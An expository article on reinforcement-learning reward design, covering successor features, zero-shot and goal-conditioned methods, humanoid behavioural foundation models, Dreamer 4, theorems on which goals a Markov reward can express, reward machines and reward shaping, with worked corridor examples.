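In Minecraft, the reward contains a good deal of knowledge about the game. It gives +1 the first time the player obtains each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond, roughly in the order they are needed. Hafner and colleagues call this reward sparse, which it is for a 30-minute episode, but its designer knew to include items needed to get a diamond, such as a furnace and an iron pickaxe. A reward of +1 for the diamond alone would have specified the same final goal, but the agent would have had to discover the whole sequence before receiving any reward.

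The standard software interface makes the work of specifying a reward easy to overlook. Soemers and colleagues explain that the programmer of an environment writes a function that takes an action and returns both the next observation and the reward. Someone developing an algorithm downloads the code for both together. For a robot in the physical world, physics determines the next observation, but the user still has to supply the reward.

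## Reusing knowledge of the environment when the reward changes

When someone changes the reward, PPO and SAC normally have to train again, even if the environment is the same, because their networks store the combined effects of the dynamics and the reward. In the five-cell corridor, a critic trained with the +1 at cell 5 learns that cell 3 is worth 0.9. It doesn't learn that cell 3 is two steps from either end, which the agent would need if the +1 moved to cell 1. With SAC, a program can recalculate the rewards in the replay buffer to avoid collecting new data, but the critic and the actor still have to train again.

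In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out that designers often adjust rewards by trial and error, and that rerunning the same algorithm for each version can waste a lot of data. Several methods avoid this waste by storing what they learn about the environment separately from the reward.

### Successor features

In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed describing each state by how often the agent can expect to visit every other state under a given policy, with later visits discounted. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea from states to features, which are numbers that describe what happened in a step. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features $\phi$, with weights $w$:

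$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

The weights are constants, so they come out of the expected value when we substitute this into the definition of $Q$:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\phi_{t+2} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3} + \cdots\bigr]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The successor features $\psi^\pi$ are the expected discounted sums of the features. They depend on the dynamics and the policy, but not on the weights. An algorithm can learn them the same way as an ordinary value function, with each feature in place of the reward.

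Suppose the features in the corridor are "entered 5" and "entered 1", and the agent has learned two policies, always go right and always go left. From cell 4, going right enters cell 5 at once, so its successor features are (1, 0). Going left enters cell 1 on the third step, so its successor features are (0, 0.81). With the original weights (1, 0), the two policies are worth 1 and 0. If the weights change to (1, 1.5), the policies are worth 1 and 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.215, so the agent goes left after two multiplications, with no new learning.

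### Generalised policy improvement

Successor features quickly show how good a stored policy is under a new reward, but the best policy for that reward may not be in the store. Barreto and colleagues therefore combine the stored policies. In each state, the agent considers taking each action once and then following each stored policy, and picks the action with the highest value:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

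They call this generalised policy improvement. With weights of (1, 1.2), it uses a different policy in different parts of the corridor:

| Cell | Value of always right | Value of always left | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.2 | left |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.08 | left |
| 4 | 1 | 0.972 | right |

The combined policy can also do things that no stored policy does. Suppose both ends become harmful, with weights of (−1, −1). Both stored policies walk into an end. But in cell 4, stepping right gives an immediate reward of −1, while stepping left and then following either stored policy gives a return of −0.81, so the agent steps left. In cell 2 it steps right for the same reason. Because it repeats the comparison at every step, it stays around the middle forever and never receives the penalty.

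Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy's value is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below that of any stored policy, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the value estimates and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 could lower its value by up to 2. A second theorem limits how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible policy. The limit grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent has trained on, so an agent should do well on a task that resembles an old one.

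In one experiment, an agent had to pick up objects in four rooms and reach a goal. The rewards for the three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, with each change creating a new task, for 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies without them, and that method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

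In another experiment, the agent trained on moving a simulated arm to four targets and also improved on eight targets it had not trained on. The improvement is less impressive because the researchers had supplied the distances to all twelve targets as features, including the eight used for the test.

The choice of features limits which rewards the method can handle. For example, no weighted sum of "entered 5" and "entered 1" can express the goal of visiting cell 3 as often as possible in the corridor. The closest fit gives both features a weight of 0, which makes every action look equally good. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly, but these guarantees are only useful when some weighted sum of the features comes close to the reward.

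### Exploring before there is a reward

Jin and colleagues ask how much experience an agent needs to prepare for any reward function. They divide learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in the environment without a reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy using only the data recorded during exploration.

Their algorithm explores using rewards it generates itself. For each state and time step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses an existing algorithm to find policies that get there. It then runs policies chosen at random from this collection and records what happens. In the planning phase, it estimates the dynamics $P$ from the records and applies dynamic programming to whatever reward it is given.

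For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the number of exploration episodes grows roughly as

$$\frac{S^2 A H^5}{\epsilon^2}$$

Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that prepares for every reward needs on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. When a single reward is known in advance, on the order of $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough. Preparing for every reward therefore takes about $S$ times as much data, or 100 times as much in an environment with 100 states. Roughly speaking, a learner with one reward needs to estimate only the average value of the next state, while a learner preparing for all rewards needs to estimate the probability of each possible next state.

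The agent needs much less extra data if it only has to prepare for a fixed set of $N$ rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for this case whose data requirement grows with the logarithm of $N$ and has no extra factor of $S$.

The algorithm may ignore a state that no policy reaches more than once in a million episodes, because with rewards between 0 and 1, such a state can hardly affect the expected return. But if a designer wanted a penalty of ten million for reaching that state, such as a rare accident, it would matter a great deal, and the agent might have no data on it.

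These results apply to environments with a limited number of separate states, which excludes a humanoid robot, whose joint angles vary continuously.

### Goal-conditioned learning and hindsight relabelling

A more limited approach prepares only for rewards given for reaching a goal. The policy receives the goal as an additional input, so a single network can learn $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ for many goals $g$. For example, a robot arm's policy might receive the position to which the arm should push a puck.

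Such rewards are usually sparse. As *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, an agent that never reaches the goal gets the same −1 at every step and learns nothing from the attempt.

Hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method, uses these failures. If the puck stops 20 centimetres to the left of its target, the program stores the attempt again as though that spot had been the target. The attempt now counts as a success, so the network learns how to push a puck there. This is valid because, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains, the goal does not affect the dynamics. The same actions would have moved the puck in the same way whatever the target. But the policy would probably have chosen different actions for the new goal, so the method needs an off-policy algorithm such as SAC.

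Relabelling also creates a natural progression. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) notes that the substituted goals are at first easy enough for random behaviour to reach, and move closer to the intended goals as the agent improves. However, *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) warns that if the intended goals are very far from the start, the agent may keep learning from failures without ever getting near them.

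The program also needs a rule that identifies which goal a state achieves. Someone has to decide, for example, that the puck's position matters and its orientation does not. A policy trained to reach positions cannot follow an instruction such as "push the puck slowly", because that instruction specifies a speed rather than a position.

### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to handle any reward in a given environment, with no further training or planning once the reward is known. The forward-backward method, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2021, attempts this without hand-chosen features. It is based on the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$, the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the reward depends only on the state the agent enters, then

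$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

A complete table of $M$ would need an entry for every pair of states, for every action and policy. The method approximates it with two networks, $F$ (forward) and $B$ (backward), each of which outputs a short list of numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the data, and $z$ is a list of numbers that selects a policy. The policy $\pi_z$ picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, describe the procedure:

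1. Collect transitions without rewards.
2. Train $F$, $B$ and the policy on these transitions, for many random values of $z$.
3. When a reward function arrives, calculate the reward for a sample of recorded states and average $r(s)B(s)$ over the sample. Call the result $z_r$.
4. Run the policy $\pi_{z_r}$.

Substituting the approximation into the formula for $Q$ gives $F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$ for every policy $\pi_z$. When $z = z_r$, this is the quantity that the policy maximises when it picks an action, so $\pi_{z_r}$ always picks the action with the highest $Q$ under its own policy. A policy that does this satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so $\pi_{z_r}$ would be optimal for any reward if the approximation were exact.

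With lists of finite length, the policies are exactly optimal only for a limited family of rewards, as with successor features. But a few well-chosen features can cover many tasks. On a ring of 1,000 positions, where the agent can step either way, a sine and a cosine of the position are enough to get the best policy for reaching any position. Simple coordinates can be a much worse choice. In a maze, the agent's $x$ and $y$ coordinates fully describe its state, but a weighted sum of them can only reward going as far as possible in some direction, not stopping at a particular point.

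Touati and colleagues tested the forward-backward method on 13 tasks with a simulated maze, two-legged walker, cheetah and four-legged robot. They used three datasets, each recorded by a different exploration algorithm. For comparison, they trained TD3 separately for each task on the same data with rewards added. The forward-backward method reached 81% of TD3's performance on average, and 85% on the best dataset. The best version of successor features reached 74%.

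These percentages measure what the method loses by not knowing the reward in advance, but not what both methods lose when the data is poor. On one dataset, even TD3 did badly on all the four-legged robot's tasks because the recorded behaviour lacked what it needed.

Rare rewards cause another problem at the third step. The experiments used samples of 10,000 states for every environment except the maze, where the program received the goal directly. If only one recorded state in a million earns a reward, a sample of that size will almost certainly contain no rewarded states. Every term in the average is then 0, and the policy receives no information about the task.

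### Humanoid robots

Researchers have since scaled this method up into behavioural foundation models. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) defines such a model as an agent trained on data that isn't specific to any task to approximate the best policies for rewards that people specify later.

Data coverage is especially difficult for a humanoid, which has many joints and falls over easily, so undirected exploration produces little useful data. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati et al., 2025) addressed this with about 29 hours of human motion capture. Its model, Meta Motivo, combines forward-backward training with a second network that learns to distinguish the simulated humanoid's movements from the recorded ones. The policy earns a bonus for movements that resemble the recordings.

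On 45 rewards that the model had not trained on, it reached 61% of the performance of TD3 trained from scratch for each one. A larger version reached 72%. The smaller model took about 12 seconds to process a reward and carry out the task. A planning method with access to the exact simulator scored 18% higher but needed at least 30 minutes.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare videos of Meta Motivo and TD3. The participants judged that the two completed the reward tasks about equally often, but found Meta Motivo more natural in 83% of cases and TD3 more natural in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how a person would walk, so TD3 could score well with a strange gait. The motion recordings steered Meta Motivo toward humanlike movement, but they also limited it, and it struggled with tasks unlike the recordings, such as movements on the ground.

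*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) put a similar model on a physical robot, the Unitree G1. One policy could follow recorded motions, reach poses and respond to rewards for walking speed, wrist height or crouching. Because $z_r$ is an average of rewards multiplied by $B$, adding two rewards adds their $z_r$ values. The team used this to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. The reward tests on the real robot were demonstrations of selected tasks, so they give no success rate.

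In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the deployable model with an idealised version that had complete information about the robot's state and trained without random changes to the physics. The deployable model did 26% worse on rewards, 2% worse on following motions and 11% worse on reaching poses. For one reward, a few attempts went very badly. They suspect this was because the small random sample of states gave a poor $z_r$.

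BFM-Zero also used hand-written penalties during training, for example to keep joints away from their limits. These penalties shaped the policy's behavior, so changing them would require retraining the policy.

Changing the robot's body also causes problems, because $F$ and $B$ encode the dynamics. With a 4-kilogram weight attached to its torso, the robot could not balance on one leg for more than 5 seconds. The team then searched for a better $z$ without changing the networks, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

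Meta Motivo could not handle tasks with objects. *I-BFM* (2026) adds recordings of interactions with objects to the training data, and reports that one humanoid policy can carry, push or kick an object when given new rewards, without further policy training. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier work that used language or video in place of a reward function, which may be easier for people, though they still have to decide what the robot should do.

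### Dreamer 4

A world model, such as DreamerV3's, also separates the dynamics from the reward, but it predicts one step at a time instead of summarising the long-term future under particular policies. However, DreamerV3 collected its data by pursuing one reward in the environment.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without acting in the game during training. Its world model first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers then added a policy that imitated the players on 20 tasks and a network that predicted each task's reward. Finally, reinforcement learning improved the policy on sequences that the world model generated.

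Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 one-hour test episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. DreamerV3's diamond rate can't be fairly compared with Dreamer 4's, because DreamerV3 trained in the game and played under different conditions.

The world model learned most of what it knew from video alone. When the team provided the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy and the full benefit on another.

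A policy trained inside a model can learn to rely on the model's mistakes. To look for such mistakes, the team asked a person to play inside the world model. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed into something else. A policy that depended on such a change would fail in the real game.

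The team reduced this risk by training the model's predictions on a representative sample of play, since a sample of selected successes would have made the predictions too optimistic. They also penalised the policy for moving far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation.

Unlike the forward-backward method, Dreamer 4 needs further training for each new reward. This training doesn't require new play, but it does require a way to recognise success. For the 20 tasks, the recordings already contained labels for events such as obtaining an item, and the researchers turned these into rewards. They also specified the order in which the agent should attempt the tasks to reach a diamond. If someone wanted Dreamer 4 to build an attractive house, the same world model could predict how the blocks would fit together, but no label in the recordings marks a house as attractive.

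## Which goals a reward function can express

To make Dreamer 4 build an attractive house, somebody would have to turn "attractive" into a number for each step. Like the other algorithms described so far, Dreamer 4 can pursue a goal only if some reward function gives the highest expected return to the behaviour the designer wants, and for some goals no such function exists.

### The reward hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

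In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal" is a good way to think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". The scalar signal is the reward, a single number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when the hypothesis holds.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the stronger claim that an agent's intelligence, with all its abilities, can be explained as a means of getting as much reward as possible. They argue that maximising even a simple reward requires many skills if the environment is rich enough. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may need to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and set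 up a company. The agent would develop perception, language and social intelligence because they help it collect more pebbles.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that it comes without specific evidence. The pebble example shows that these skills would be useful, but not that any algorithm would learn them. An agent that never finds its first reward, like DreamerV3 on DeepSea, can't learn from it.

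In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to using a single number as the reward. They accept Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar can represent several objectives as a weighted sum, but point out that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose a taxi can take three routes, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for safety and speed, and its owner wants every trip to be tolerable on both. Only the third route qualifies. But if the weights are positive and add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 4, and at least one of the other routes gets 5 or more. The owner could reward the third route directly, but only after working out that it is the right one.

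Silver and his co-authors acknowledge that methods that handle several objectives or risk may suit particular applications, though they prefer a general solution. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a list of rewards is more general, since it can contain just one reward. They concede that a scalar reward is enough for learning, imitation and the emergence of language, though not for the full complexity of human language.

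Biology provides evidence both for several objectives and for a single one. Animals have separate drives for food, water and company, but evolution produced those drives while selecting for reproductive fitness alone. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent might likewise develop internal objectives from one reward, but they think it more practical to build the objectives in.

Silver and Sutton have since addressed part of the problem. In a passage quoted in the post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, they acknowledge that a single reward seems, at first glance, unsuited to an AI that users can steer towards whatever they want. They suggest using a neural network to adapt the reward to the user.

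### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues replace the vague word "goal" with a preference between histories, where a history is a finite record of everything the agent observed and did. Because outcomes can be uncertain, the preference also has to cover gambles between histories. They then ask what such preferences must be like for a reward to reproduce them. Four of the conditions come from the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

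- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare fails this condition.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

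Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when each outcome can be given a number $u$, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the option with higher expected utility. Here each outcome is a whole history. One could then define the reward for a step as how much it raises the utility of the history so far, but that reward might depend on everything since the start. The usual kind of reward, a Markov reward, depends only on the latest step.

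A fifth condition closes this gap. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step $t$ in front of both. The strength of the preference between them may shrink, but only by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the step and not on the futures:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A)-u(B)\bigr]$$

Bowling and colleagues state this without utilities, as indifference between two gambles, and call it temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Its consequence is easy to derive. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of the step alone. Then

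$$u(t\cdot A)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

This is the return, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of later rewards. The theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward and discount reproduce them. The reward is unique except for its scale.

The discount in this theorem can differ from step to step, but most algorithms use a fixed discount. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) replaces the fifth condition with a version for a fixed discount.

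A goal that puts a hard limit on an average violates the independence condition. An example is a delivery firm that wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget.

| Plan | Earnings | Energy use relative to budget |
|---|---|---|
| Slow van | 1 | exactly on budget |
| Fast van | 10 | 1 over |
| Van stays parked | 0 | 1 under |

The firm prefers the slow van to the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit. If each plan is mixed half and half with staying parked, the fast mixture exactly meets the limit on average and earns 5, while the slow mixture earns 0.5, so the preference reverses. By the theorem, no reward reproduces the firm's preferences. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

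People's actual choices often violate these conditions too. Bowling and colleagues answer that behaviour and goals differ, and that their theorem concerns goals that someone can state rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it does little to help a designer whose wishes are inconsistent.

### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from behaviour in a known environment. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through a reward. Alice can define her task in three ways:

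- as a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
- as an ordering of policies, for instance great, good and terrible, with indifference about the rest;
- as an ordering of trajectories, which can express a task such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the halfway point within twenty".

A reward captures the first kind of task if the acceptable policies, and only those, have the highest possible value from the starting state. For the two orderings, the values of the policies or the returns of the trajectories must follow the order Alice chose. Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures.

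A simplified version of one of their examples has two doors. A robot alternates between them forever, starting at door 1, and leaves the door open or shut at each visit. Alice wants exactly one door open and doesn't care which. The state records only which door the robot is at. OS is the policy "door 1 open, door 2 shut", and OO, SO and SS are the other three policies.

Any Markov reward consists of four numbers, one for each choice at each door. The value of a policy is the number for its choice at door 1 plus the number for its choice at door 2, each multiplied by a factor that depends only on the door. OS and SO together use all four numbers once, and so do OO and SS. Therefore

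$$V(\text{OS})+V(\text{SO})=V(\text{OO})+V(\text{SS})$$

If OS and SO both have the highest possible value, the two unacceptable policies must have it as well. Requiring only that both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones doesn't help, because the left side of the equation would then have to exceed the right. This is true for any discount factor. The task violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition, because whether "open" is better than "shut" at door 2 depends on the step before it.

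Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is less troubling. The task requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches, and no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in that state. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, because both policies produce the same history.

### Finding the reward when there is one

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

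1. List the acceptable policies and their neighbours, meaning policies outside the set that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Use the environment dynamics to compute how often each listed policy visits each state, with later visits discounted.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum of them, with the visit counts as weights.
4. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value and every neighbour to be worse by at least a margin $\epsilon$. Make $\epsilon$ as large as possible.
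5. If $\epsilon$ is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward works.

The fourth step is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. In the door example, the neighbours are OO and SS. Both must be worse than the acceptable policies by $\epsilon$, but the equation above makes their average equal to that of the acceptable policies, so $\epsilon$ cannot exceed zero.

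Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function. The share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike. However, these results are for random sets of policies, which are rarely what people want.

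The algorithm needs the environment's dynamics, and the answer can depend on them. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward is suitable in all of them.

### Trade-offs, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, begin with a case where the reward hypothesis holds. If the task is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a Markov reward for it always exists. For instance, the designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes the action that this policy would take, and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate consider this too weak a test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. The reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. They ask when a Markov reward can reproduce a whole ordering of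 policies, and find three classes of task where it usually can't.

When a task has several objectives, a single reward can reproduce an ordering of policies only if a weighted sum of the objectives gives the same ordering. Except in trivial cases, this rules out maximising the worst-scoring objective, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and ranking one objective strictly above another.

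Their second class is aversion to risk. Most people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a function that grows more slowly as its input rises, such as the square root. The certain option then scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. In reinforcement learning, the square root would have to apply to the total return, and a Markov reward can't do this because the reward for a step doesn't depend on the total so far. Under the square root, an extra point is worth 1 to an agent that has nothing and about 0.05 to one that already has 99. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank all trajectories alike, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, provided the discount factor is at least 0.5.

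This can be reconciled with *Reward is enough*, which lists risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar can represent. If the state includes the running total, the designer can set the final reward of the episode to the square root of that total. Without the total in the state, this works only in special environments, such as those where only one route leads to each state.

The third class, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". In the five-cell corridor, where entering cell 1 or cell 5 ends the episode, a penalty for entering either end expresses this instruction. If a one-way door then lets the agent into cell 4 but not back out, cell 4 becomes a trap that the same reward doesn't penalise. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward exists for any one environment, but that no single reward works in every environment unless the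 task can be restated without referring to what the agent could do. Someone would have to list the traps in each environment, which requires knowing its dynamics, and reinforcement learning is meant to work without that knowledge.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to add memory to the state. If the robot's state also records what it did at the previous door, a reward of +1 for doing the opposite captures Alice's task. The learning algorithm stays the same, but the number of states can double with every yes-or-no fact the agent must remember, so 20 such facts can multiply it by about a million. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses this growth by starting with preferences over full histories and reducing them to a smaller state. In one of its examples, a consumer's enjoyment depends on habit, and a running measure of that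 habit can replace the full record of past consumption.

A reward machine organises the memory. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues presented the idea in 2018. The machine has a few internal states, changes state when certain events occur, and gives rewards that depend on its state. Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 3 and has to visit cell 2 before leaving through cell 5:

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
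|---|---|---|---|
| cell 2 not yet visited | enters cell 2 | 0 | cell 2 visited |
| cell 2 not yet visited | enters cell 5 | 0 | end |
| cell 2 visited | enters cell 5 | +1 | end |

The agent receives the machine state along with its cell, so unmodified PPO can learn to go left from cell 3 at first and right later, which earns a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. However, the designer has to choose the events and supply a program that detects them. The number of machine states can also grow quickly. Recording which of ten errands are done takes 1,024 states if they can be done in any order.

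*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can produce an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can't. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "eventually reach the goal", can produce that ordering too. But when the policies and the environment are deterministic, each policy either satisfies a formula in this logic or doesn't, so the formula can't rank three policies from best to worst.

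Other repairs keep several rewards separate. For the two doors, one reward could count openings and another could count closings, with a minimum required for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some group of rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Someone still has to decide how the rewards combine, and the standard algorithms need changes. If the combination is a smooth function $U$ of the expected returns $J_1,\dots,J_k$, the chain rule gives

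$$\nabla_\theta U=\sum_i\frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla_\theta J_i$$

Each term on the right contains an ordinary policy gradient, with a weight that changes as the policy improves. Skalse and Abate suggest using this to build an actor-critic algorithm, but don't develop one themselves.

A designer can also rank several rewards in strict order of importance. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) characterises the preferences that call for such a ranking, which arise when the continuity condition fails. It shows that the best policies under ranked rewards keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case, but that they lose these properties when the designer instead maximises one reward while setting limits on others.

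However, people rarely mean strict priority. A taxi that puts safety strictly before speed would accept any delay to reduce the chance of an accident by one in a billion, so it would probably never drive at all. An owner who says that safety comes first most likely wants a very large weight on safety, which a single reward can express.

### No reward, or no one who can write it

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence and the preference it expresses to the sentence's meaning. A designer can fail because no reward function expresses the intended preference, or because one does but the designer can't find it.

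The second failure is probably more common in practice, though nobody seems to have counted. A reward exists for any single deterministic policy, and adding memory extends this to behaviour that depends on the past. But this reward gives +1 for each correct action, so it's useless to anyone who doesn't already know the correct actions. Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about a squirrel. We can describe its behaviour as maximising a reward for survival, but that doesn't help anyone build a reward that produces a squirrel.

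In a grid experiment by Abel and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal without falling into a fire, on a floor where 35% of its moves slipped sideways. Alice accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. A reward function could express this task, and with it the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward for this grid, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent's final policies over 50 runs did not fully match Alice's, even though that reward looks reasonable.

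In a larger task, the designer must choose many more such numbers. Abel and colleagues cite the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". No theorem rules out a reward function for a careful household robot, but someone has to decide how to weigh a scuffed wall against a dropped fork.

The impossibility results matter most for hard limits and risk, where a designer could spend months adjusting a reward weight when no weight would work. A badly chosen reward is hard to distinguish from a task that no reward can express, because the agent does something unwanted in both cases. The algorithm that distinguishes them needs the environment's full dynamics and a list of acceptable policies, and nobody has either for a household robot.

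## Writing a reward by hand or with a language model

Even when a suitable reward function exists, its designer usually faces a trade-off between matching the true objective and making the reward easy to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that exactly matches a task's true measure of success is often sparse, so in practice people tend to replace it with a denser one. A denser reward guides the agent along the way instead of rewarding only success, which makes it easier to learn from but can change the goal.

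### How a bonus changes the goal

In the five-cell corridor, the agent starts in cell 3, earns +1 for entering cell 5 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the designer finds learning too slow and adds a bonus of 0.3 for entering cell 4, which is on the way. Going straight to cell 5 now earns 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.

But the agent can also step back from cell 4 to cell 3 and collect the bonus again. If it circles between the two cells forever, it earns 0.3 on every second step:

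$$0.3\,(1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \cdots) = \frac{0.3}{1-0.81} \approx 1.58$$

The best policy is now never to finish. An algorithm that learned to circle would be working correctly.

Circling beats finishing only if the bonus is above about 0.21, so a smaller bonus would have been harmless. That limit depends on the discount factor, and drops to about 0.02 when the factor is 0.99. If a designer tested a bonus of 0.1 and later raised the discount factor to 0.99 to make the agent more far-sighted, the reward would stop working. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists discounting as a source of misaligned rewards, alongside shaping and trial and error.

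In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

Giving each bonus only once, as the Minecraft reward does for its twelve items, prevents circling but not detours. If the corridor's designer gives a single bonus of 0.3 for visiting cell 2, the best policy is to go left, collect it, and walk back to cell 5. That earns 0.3 + 0.9³ = 1.03, compared with 0.9 for going straight to cell 5.

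### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward shaping that avoids both problems. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. Each step then earns an extra reward, equal to the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

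$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, discounting them as usual:

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \bigl[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \cdots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

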